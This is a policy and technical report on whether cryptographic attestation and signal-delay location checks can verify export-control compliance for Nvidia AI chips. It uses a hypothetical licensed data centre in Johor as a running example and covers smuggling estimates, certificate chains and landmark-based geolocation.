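# Cryptographic tracking and attestation of AI chips for export-control compliance: what it can verify and what it cannot

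## What has to be proved, and why is paperwork not enough?

Cryptographic tracking and attestation techniques let a distant party check facts about an AI chip. The chip uses a secret key to sign statements about itself, such as its identity and the software it started up with, and the distant party checks the signatures. Governments have become interested in these techniques because of two kinds of rule. The United States limits where its most capable AI chips may go and who may have them, and some countries have data-residency rules, which require data to stay within a given territory. Compliance with these rules depends on which chips are in a data centre, what they are running, and for whom, and nobody can see these things from outside.

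### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers US export controls. Its earlier measures against China dealt with chipmaking equipment and with named companies such as Huawei. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports that in October 2022 the Commerce Department began to control all advanced chips with certain characteristics. The department tightened and widened the controls a year later. BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which combines operations per second with the bit length of the numbers processed.

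In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Framework, which capped chip imports even for friendly countries. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), each country in the middle tier, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. That is roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s, which are used to train and run large AI models. The caps were short-lived, and by May the Trump administration was working on a replacement, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

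US policy on chip sales to China has gone back and forth. In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. Washington later decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that those sales would help Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term without altering China's push to build its own chips. Rules for some other destinations have become stricter. The Commerce Department has said that advanced-chip shipments to five countries will require licences, with an exception for US-headquartered firms, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

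Under all these versions, the same H100 can be legal in one building and illegal in another, and its legal status can change even though the chip does not. Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place, owner or use that its export authorisation does not allow.

### From the designer to the data centre

Suppose that BIS has licensed the export of 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state facing Singapore. At the usual eight chips per server, that makes 125 servers. Nvidia designs the chip, other companies manufacture it, and Nvidia may never deal with the buyer in Johor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the possible routes. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors usually sell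 to resellers, which are numerous, small and spread around the world.

Each of those sales is an opportunity for smuggling, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. He added that American law enforcement has trouble noticing a diversion or intervening because the chips are made outside the United States. Grunewald described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

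The seller has limited legal reason to keep track of the chips after the sale. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's actions only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the goods. They must ask questions if a deal raises red flags, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. The reseller is also liable, even if it is foreign, but tracing chips through a foreign company's books may be impractical unless its government cooperates. A shipment leaving Johor would not attract much notice either, because lorries full of AI servers also leave the state for legitimate reasons. Super Micro's new plant there can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month (TrendForce, 2025).

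The remaining evidence for the Johor order is its paperwork, which would include the licence, a statement of end user and end use (who will ultimately use the chips, and what for), invoices, a bill of lading and a warehouse receipt. Each document records what somebody declared on a particular day. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low in effectiveness because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind layers of companies. They expect such checks to work only against opponents of low to moderate sophistication. Even if the papers are honest, BIS may have no document that lists what is in the Johor racks today, because export filings add up what a company has shipped over time and the general recordkeeping rule does not require inventory logs.

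Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the end users in deals worth around $390 million (Fortune, March 2025). At the national level, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is only a clue, because two countries' figures for the same trade can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

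In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an employee and an outside broker in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The broker signed a plea agreement in September. In December prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive to the case and alleged that part of the diversion was for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) describes one alleged deal, in which a Japanese front company was to buy more than 1,000 servers and send them on to Megaspeed. Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators set up replica servers for inspectors to look at.

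Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said chips could leak along the supply chain on the way to data centres, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China*). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require checks on where exported chips are.

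### How many chips go missing

Nobody has counted the chips that reach China illegally. Tavenner cites an unattributed estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined, which is consistent with the 466,000 that Epoch AI published in April 2026. Epoch AI usually gives its estimate as computing power, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is higher than the chip count because many smuggled chips are newer models, each more powerful than an H100. If the median is right, smuggled chips provide about a third of China's total AI computing power.

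Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. First, it collected public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for claims that may be false, and scaled the result up to include undetected diversion. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scaling is largely guesswork. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diversion has come to light, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it allows for anything between 10 and 80 percent. Second, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each one sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

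Two earlier estimates come out lower, though well within the same range. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI's comparison of the three gives these medians and ranges:

| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100-equivalents |
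|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the later two both borrow from the CNAS model. The case evidence also comes mostly from two allegations on which no court has yet ruled. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of diversion cases. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the front company in the original Super Micro indictment as separate, but prosecutors have since tied the Super Micro defendants to Megaspeed, so the two entries may partly overlap. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's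 sites found the equivalent of some 86,000, and Epoch AI entered the difference of 50,000. The missing chips may not be in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went there.

Very little of the smuggling is visible in public trade records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the records, and it considers its findings almost certainly an understatement. Large-scale smuggling seems well established, but its size is known only to within a factor of five or so.

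### Five separate claims

An official who wants to know whether the Johor licensee is keeping to its licence is really asking several questions. Avellar and Grunewald divide verification into end location, end user and end use. Cryptographic systems bring in two more, the identity of the chip and its software, since evidence from a counterfeit or doctored chip is of little use for anything else. In full, with what each would mean in Johor:

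1. This is a genuine, identified chip. The device that answers is an Nvidia H100, and it is one of the 1,000 on the licence. It is not a cheaper card with a new label, or a program imitating an H100.
2. It is in this place. The chip is in the licensed data centre or, if the official will settle for less, somewhere in Malaysia and not in China.
3. It runs this software. The firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip, is a version Nvidia released, and nobody has altered it or switched off its protections.
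4. This party uses it. The company named on the licence has the use of the chip, or a customer whom that company may lawfully serve.
5. The user puts it to this purpose. If the licence application promised weather forecasting for commercial clients, nobody is training a model for a foreign army on it.

Almost any combination of these claims can be true while the others are false. An H100 on a market stall in Shenzhen may be genuine and run Nvidia's current firmware. A chip can also be in a permitted location while its users are the concern. In 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025) that June. If the report is right, the chips never left Malaysia, and a location check would have found nothing wrong.

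The engineers could in principle have stayed at home and used the chips over a network. None of the smuggling estimates above includes this kind of remote access, in which the customer never possesses the chips. Epoch AI left it out because, as of April 2026, US rules generally permitted it, subject to end-use limits and sanctions screening. BIS addressed remote access in a November 2026 rule.

### The cryptographic tools

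In remote attestation, a device sends signed evidence of its identity and software to a distant party, called the verifier, which checks the evidence. The procedure relies on a few standard cryptographic techniques.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns any input, whether a sentence or a whole firmware image, into a string of 256 bits. In hexadecimal, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the hash to one that begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a verifier that holds the right hash for Nvidia's firmware can recognise the firmware without receiving a copy of it.

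A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer has two mathematically linked keys: a secret key that it never reveals and a public key that it can give to anyone. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. If the hash of the chip's statement is 4, the chip raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The verifier raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the same as the hash. If someone had changed the statement in transit so that its hash was 5, the remainder would not match the hash.

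The scheme works because 33 is 3 × 11, and the two powers, 3 and 7, multiply to 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. This makes the two powers undo each other. Anyone can factor 33 and work out the secret key, so security depends on using a much larger number. If the number is hundreds of digits long, the best known methods on ordinary computers would take far too long to factor it. Many chips use a different kind of arithmetic, based on elliptic curves, but the two keys play the same roles.

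The verifier now knows that the holder of some key signed the statement, but not that the key belongs to an H100, since anybody with a laptop can make a pair of keys. That link comes from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by someone else, that a particular public key belongs to a particular device. Nvidia might use a factory key to sign "this public key belongs to chip 417", and use its master key to sign a second certificate for the factory key. The verifier follows this certificate chain up to the master key, which it has to accept on other grounds, for instance because Nvidia published it. The attestation key is the secret key at the bottom of the chain, tied to one device and used to sign its evidence.

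The operator in Johor could record a signed statement from each of the 1,000 chips, sell the chips, and send in the recordings whenever someone asked. To prevent this, the verifier begins each check with a challenge, a long random number that it has not used before, and the chip must sign that number together with its statement. An old recording fails because it contains an old number. But the operator can still forward the new number over the internet to a chip in Shenzhen and send back that chip's valid signature.

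A valid signature on a fresh challenge therefore establishes that someone or something with access to the secret key has just signed this statement. Whether the statement is true depends on assumptions that the signature cannot prove. One is that the key exists only inside the chip. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the die, where removing it would be very difficult. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might still extract it. Another assumption is that the circuits and code that compose the statement report accurately. The statement must also concern something the chip can measure. An H100 can compute a hash of its own firmware, but it cannot sense which country it is in or who is paying for its time. If the chip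 were in a warehouse in Shenzhen and altered firmware wrote "located in Johor" into the report, the chip would still sign the report and the signature would be valid.

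## What does a chip prove when it attests?

Engineers used remote attestation on laptops, phones and network equipment before they applied it to AI chips. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gave the procedure a common vocabulary. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The device, called the attester, produces evidence. A verifier checks that evidence, and a relying party acts on the result, for instance by letting a laptop onto a company network. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can produce reliable evidence, and a reference value provider supplies the known good values that the verifier compares with the evidence.

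In Johor, each H100 would be an attester, and BIS, or an auditor working for it, would be the relying party. Nvidia can fill every other role. It certifies the chips, publishes the reference values and runs a cloud verifier, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). BIS would therefore depend on Nvidia, which sold the chips, for most of what it learned about them. Running a separate verifier helps only a little, because even a locally installed GPU verifier gets its reference values and revocation data from Nvidia, according to Intel (2026), which offers its own attestation service.

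### From the factory to the verdict

Much of the H100's security design is unpublished. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the GPU and comparing what they saw with patents and public talks.

The procedure starts in the factory, where Nvidia burns a secret device identity key into fuses on each GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Each GPU has a different key, and nobody can change it later. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for a manufacturer to put a key on a device. The manufacturer can generate the key elsewhere and copy it in, but then the secret exists outside the device for a time and the factory has to guard it. Or the device can generate the key itself and never reveal it. Even then, the factory must make sure it certifies the right public key,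 because an attacker who substituted his own would receive a genuine certificate for it.

Each time the device starts, a small program in read-only memory runs first. Before it hands over control, it takes a measurement (a hash) of the next piece of code, which then measures the one after that. Each measurement has to come before the code runs because a malicious program, once running, could report a false hash of itself. Nothing measures the first program. It is part of the root of trust, the hardware and first code that every later check relies on, and the verifier can only rely on the manufacturer's assurances about it.

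The H100 combines this chain of measurements with secure boot, which blocks firmware that lacks Nvidia's signature. The measurements show which of Nvidia's signed releases the GPU loaded, which an outsider could not learn from secure boot alone. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two security processors on the GPU produces the attestation report, because an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents identify different ones. They consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

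During start-up, the GPU also derives its attestation key by combining the fused secret with measurements of certain firmware. It then uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. If that firmware changes, the GPU derives a different attestation key, which the old certificate doesn't match.

The verifier can then send its challenge, called a nonce. The GPU replies using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets one hardware component authenticate another and request its measurements. On Hopper GPUs, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU includes the nonce in its report and signs the report with the attestation key. An H100 report has room for 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration, plus data identifying the driver and firmware versions.

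The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old recording only if the operator does not choose it. In the GPU-only procedure that Intel documents, the client software generates the nonce. That is reasonable when a company uses its own software to check a GPU it rents, but for the Johor chips, BIS would have to choose the nonces itself.

The verifier then makes four checks:

1. It follows the certificate chain. On the H100 there are five certificates, for the attestation key, the device, the factory provisioning authority, the GPU model and Nvidia's root. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
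2. It asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.
3. It checks the signature on the report, and that the report contains the nonce it sent.
4. It fetches the reference integrity manifests, Nvidia's signed lists of the correct hashes for each driver and firmware release, and compares them with the measurements. One mismatch is enough for the GPU to fail.

Anyone can look up the manifests. An IETF wiki page on Nvidia's public service shows one named NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, which covers a single driver release for the H100's chip design.

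Finally, the verifier signs a result. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two routes for delivering it. In the passport model, the Johor operator would get the result from the verifier and present it to BIS. In the background-check model, the operator would send the raw evidence to BIS, and BIS would pass it to the verifier. Results expire quickly; the sample token in Intel's documentation is valid for five minutes after issue.

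NRAS has supported the H100 since July 2023 and the newer Blackwell generation since January 2025, according to Nvidia's *Releases* page. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* confirms that the procedure for a single GPU is the same on both. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia's newer monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, attests only Blackwell and the later Vera Rubin GPUs. It therefore could not attest the Johor chips.

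### The processor's report

An ordinary processor runs the customer's program, sends data to the GPU and collects the results, so whoever controls the processor largely controls what the GPU does. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which keeps a customer's data secret from the data centre's operator, therefore relies on security features in the processor.

The main such feature is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each isolate an entire virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that has its own operating system and shares a physical server with others. Normally the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, can read everything inside them. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that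 the hypervisor never has (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Nvidia's mode extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the virtual machine.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies that the server needs an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. The Johor data centre could not use the mode if it had bought servers with older processors. The mode also reduces speed somewhat. Nvidia advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, but the tests it reports there, which ran a large language model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, show throughput falling by 1.0 to 7.5 percent depending on the load. An operator with no confidential data to protect has little reason to switch the mode on unless a licence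 requires it.

The processor produces its own attestation report, with keys and certificates from Intel or AMD. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes Intel's version. A small protected program, the quoting enclave, generates an attestation key. A second protected program signs a certificate for that key with another key specific to the processor, and Intel issues a certificate for the processor's key. The report, which Intel calls a quote, contains a measurement of the virtual machine as it was first loaded and four registers for measurements of software that starts later. It also has 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with any data, often a nonce.

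Each register can summarise any number of components. Whenever new software loads, the processor replaces the register's value *R* with a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement *m*:

*R*(new) = hash(*R*(old), *m*)

A toy version shows why this works. Instead of using a real hash, it multiplies the old value by 10, adds the measurement, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. If the register starts at 0 and three components with measurements 12, 45 and 7 load in turn, it goes to 12, then 68, then 8. If someone tampers with the second component so that its measurement is 46, the register goes to 12, 69 and 18, which doesn't match the 8 that the verifier expects. Software cannot reset the register and can change it only through this calculation. An attacker could still get back to 8 here by loading a component with measurement 94 right after the altered one. With a real hash, nobody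 knows a practical way to find such a component.

Rezabek and colleagues note that AMD's SEV-SNP takes a measurement when a virtual machine launches but has no registers comparable to Intel's for recording what loads afterwards. A verifier can therefore learn more about that later software from an Intel server, unless the AMD machine's owner adds another way to record it.

### Why the two reports must be tied together

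If BIS required every Johor server to run an approved monitoring program alongside its eight H100s, the GPU reports would not show whether the program was running, because they measure the GPU's firmware and settings, not the customer's programs. The processor's report could cover the program, but it would not show that any GPU was attached.

Asking for both kinds of report would not be enough either. The operator could run the monitoring program in a virtual machine with no GPUs, collect eight GPU reports from a different server running something else, and submit all the reports as if they came from one machine. The signatures would still be valid and the measurements correct.

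Evidence from a machine with several components has to show that the components belong together. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device, in which a lead attester gathers evidence from the other components and attests to the layout of the whole. In an AI server, the processor is the lead attester. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential programs on clusters of servers, treats the processor as the trust anchor and includes the GPU's evidence in the combined report. One way to link the two is for software inside the protected virtual machine to open an encrypted SPDM session with the GPU, check the GPU's report and put a hash of it into the 64 free bytes of the processor's quote. The processor's signature then covers the GPU's report as well. The link is only as reliable as the software that makes it, so the verifier also has to recognise that software from its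 measurement and know that it carries out these steps correctly.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia are working on a common format for the combined result. Their July 2026 draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), has a field for whether all the components are provably bound to one another, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The engineers assume that the set of GPUs stays fixed. If someone plugs in another GPU, the old result no longer describes the machine, and the server has to attest again.

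Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request, so a full check of the Johor order would take 125 requests, one per server. Larger systems have more parts to attest together. Several of Nvidia's network cards can attest over SPDM too, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, listed a June talk on attesting a whole Vera Rubin rack, with its dozens of GPUs, processors and switches, as a single system.

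### A report from one Johor chip

BIS would normally see the verifier's result, not the GPU's raw evidence. The current version of Nvidia's format has 31 fields for each GPU, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* defines each field. The table below shows a simplified result for chip 417 of the Johor order. The nonce and device identity are invented, and the version numbers are Nvidia's examples.

| Field | Value | What follows | What does not follow |
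|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 9f3c…71, matches | The GPU signed the report after BIS chose this number | That the measurements are equally recent |
| Signature | Verified | Someone or something with the attestation key signed exactly these contents | That nobody has extracted the key from the chip |
| Certificate chain | Valid, not revoked | Nvidia certified the key as belonging to one of its GPUs | That Nvidia knows who has the GPU now |
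| Hardware model | GH100 | The GPU uses the chip design found in the H100 | That the product is an H100, since the H200 uses the same design |
| Device identity | 4170…93 | This is one particular GPU | That it is on the licence |
| Driver and firmware versions | 550.90.07 and 96.00.9F.00.01 | The verifier knows which manifests to use | That these versions are current or free of flaws |
| Measurements | Success | The measured firmware and settings match Nvidia's manifests | What program the customer is running |
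| Secure boot | True | The GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia signed | That the signed firmware is safe |
| Debugging | Disabled | The GPU's debugging facilities are off | That there is no other way in |
| Overall result | True | The GPU passed the verifier's checks | That the operator is keeping to the licence |

The device identity is probably the most useful field for export control, but by itself it is only a long number. To link that number to the Johor order, BIS would need a registry of where each chip is supposed to be and who owns it. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point with company laptops. A manufacturer's endorsement shows that a laptop is genuine and healthy, but a company that wants only its own laptops on its network also needs a list of the ones it owns.

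With such a list, BIS could send a new nonce for each of the 1,000 chips and count the distinct identities that came back. If smugglers had taken 400 chips to Shenzhen and kept them offline, only 600 could respond, and the operator could not make up the difference by having some chips respond twice. Missing responses would not prove diversion, because chips break, operators switch servers off for maintenance, and Intel warns that its service returns no token when NRAS is unavailable.

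A failed result can also be innocent. One of Intel's samples shows two GPUs in the same batch. The first passes, and the second fails because its driver and firmware versions do not match the manifests. Intel suggests the owner might quarantine such a GPU or take it offline. An inspector would want to know why the versions differed before suspecting anything worse.

### Place, owner and purpose

None of the 31 fields records where the GPU is, who owns it or what anyone is using it for. If someone moved chip 417 to Shenzhen and started it with the same firmware, its response to the same nonce could have the same value in every row of the table.

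Rezabek and colleagues point out that attestation reports from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP certify the state of a protected environment on a genuine processor but do not show where the machine is. Intel and AMD designed the technology for customers who rent machines in large data centres and worry more about the operator's software than about someone tampering with the hardware.

Nvidia does learn something about a chip's location from data outside the attestation report. The company states in its privacy notice for NRAS that it collects IP addresses along with each GPU's unique identity. If chip 417's requests began to arrive from a Chinese address, Nvidia would have reason to investigate. But the GPU does not sign the address, and an operator can send its requests through a server in Malaysia, so a Malaysian address is weak evidence that the chip is still there.

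Some field names in the combined reports could mislead an official reading a compliance file. The "mrowner" field in Intel's quote is an identifier that software assigns to the owner of the protected virtual machine, not the chip's owner, and it is all zeros in the sample in the draft by Kostal and colleagues. That draft's "purpose" field records the context of the check, such as which confidential computing mode the GPU was in. Neither field relates to the end user or end use on an export licence.

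The certificate chain is also not updated when a chip changes owners. In Intel's sample, the GPU's certificate chain has an expiry date of 31 December 9999. Unless Nvidia revokes a certificate, a chip will attest as well as it did when new, however many times it has changed hands.

### Known code and safe code

A matching measurement shows that the code is a version Nvidia released, but not what the code does. If a release contains a flaw, every GPU that loads it will still produce the hash listed in Nvidia's manifest of recognised code, and a verifier that checks only for a match will pass them all. Someone still has to examine the code and decide whether to trust it. Outsiders can do little of that for the H100, because most of its security firmware is closed.

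An overall verdict can hide a known problem. In the sample reports in the draft by Kostal and colleagues, the combined result is "affirming", meaning a pass, although the Intel part of the machine has the status "OutOfDate" and two security advisories against it. The GPU part is also "affirming", although the verifier found no reference values for two groups of measurements, including the GPU's fuses. These reports illustrate a format and are not results from a real data centre, but BIS would still have to specify what counts as a pass rather than rely on the label.

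The criteria for passing can also change, so the same evidence can pass at one time and fail at another. Until December 2024, NRAS passed GPUs running certain pre-release drivers whose manifests had a certificate on hold. Nvidia then changed the rule, and such GPUs now fail unless the requester has chosen to accept those drivers. Past results are hard to interpret without the policy that applied at the time.

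The evidence can also be out of date. The nonce proves that the signature is fresh, but Birkholz and colleagues caution that the measurements it covers may date from the last start-up. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the hardware prevents changes to the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. This protects the stored code, but an attack that exploits a bug in the running code could still change the device's behaviour without changing the recorded hashes. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, before a customer releases any secrets to the machine. An export-control check would have to repeat it, because a chip could be moved the day after it passes.

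## How can signal delay show where a chip is?

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based location verification, uses the time a message takes to travel to a chip and back. A landmark server, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

Unlike attestation alone, timing can also expose an operator in Johor who forwards the challenges to a chip in Shenzhen. The messages would have to travel to Shenzhen and back, and a landmark in Singapore could measure the extra time.

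### GPS and internet addresses

GPS is much more precise than any delay measurement, but it can be faked. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) gives GPS an accuracy of roughly 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 kilometres for delay. A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals, so anyone who can feed it false signals can control the position it reports. Researchers have done this with about $200 of equipment. In 2013, a University of Texas team steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong.

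AI Frontiers points out that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. The Johor operator would have to put an antenna outside and run a cable to the servers, and the chips would sign whatever signal the cable delivered. Some newer satellite services, such as Europe's Galileo OS-NMA, authenticate their signals, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that these may be harder to fake. IAPS warns that an attacker might be able to record genuine signals and replay them later, even if they are encrypted.

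An internet address is easier to check than a GPS position, but an operator can disguise it by sending traffic through a server in another country. IAPS considers GPS and address checks good enough for monitoring a company that is very worried about getting caught, but not for monitoring anyone with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat.

### From time to distance

Suppose the landmark receives the reply a time *t* after it sent the challenge. In that time the signal has gone to the chip and back. If *v* is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

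*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about two-thirds as fast in optical fibre. Every millisecond of round trip therefore allows for 100 km of distance in fibre, or 150 km at the full speed of light. (IAPS uses the one-way time instead, so its figure for fibre is 200 km per millisecond. The bound is the same.)

The formula holds even if the signal took a detour or one leg took longer than the other. A detour or a busy router increases *t*, which enlarges the circle around the landmark, so the chip is still inside it. A landmark should therefore send several pings and keep only the fastest reply. If five pings take 3.1, 2.4, 9.8, 2.0 and 2.7 milliseconds, the chip must be close enough to have replied in 2.0 milliseconds, and the other four readings add nothing. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical plan that builds on the IAPS report of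 the same title, suggests about 20 pings in a row.

Singapore is a good place for a landmark to check the Johor chips because it is only a few tens of kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The table shows what BIS could conclude from different reply times.

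| Fastest reply | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance at light speed | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes, but it could also be in Johor |

To rule out all of China, BIS would need a stricter limit than the one for Shenzhen. Sanya, on Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there could arrive in as little as 20 milliseconds through fibre, or a little over 13 at the speed of light in a vacuum. A limit of 10 milliseconds would exclude both cities. It would not show that the chip was in the licensed building, or even in Malaysia, since even a reply within 2 milliseconds could come from Singapore or part of Indonesia.

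The choice between the two speeds matters more when the landmark is farther away. In IAPS's example, a chip in Tokyo has its nearest landmark in Osaka. With a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka if the signal went through fibre, which rules out China. At the speed of light, the limit is about 1,400 km, which reaches into north-eastern China. IAPS tried the light-speed rule on real ping times and thought it likely that legitimate chips would fail the test often, perhaps more than half the time. But the fibre limit is less secure, because some links are faster than ordinary fibre and none can be faster than light. A landmark close to the chip largely avoids the problem, because a 2-millisecond reply shows that the chip is nearby at either speed.

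The landmark, not the chip, should measure the delay. Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security hardware for chips, explained why in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. If a chip times its own pings to well-known servers, the owner of a private data centre can set up impostors under the same internet addresses. The chip will then measure 5 milliseconds to an impostor when the real server is on another continent. Best's remedy is for the servers to authenticate themselves to the chip. If the landmark measures the delay instead, the result doesn't depend on the chip's clock, but the landmark must verify that the reply came from the right chip.

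### Several landmarks

Each landmark's reading gives a circle that must contain the chip, so a second landmark can narrow the area to where the two circles overlap. Suppose that Singapore's fastest reading is 2 milliseconds and that a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km to the north-west, gets a reply in 3.2 milliseconds. If the signals travel through fibre, the chip is within 200 km of Singapore and 320 km of Kuala Lumpur. Along the line through the two cities, the Singapore circle is 400 km across, but the Kuala Lumpur circle ends 20 km beyond Singapore, so the overlap is 220 km across. A Kuala Lumpur reading of 5 milliseconds or more would have added nothing, because its circle would have covered the whole of Singapore's.

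The position of the landmarks therefore matters more than their number, and measurements on rented GPUs support this. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested whether a customer could check a cloud provider's claims about a GPU's location. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, they got round-trip times for 30 reference points around the world. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out nine distant cities, from New York to Sydney, but not Reykjavik.

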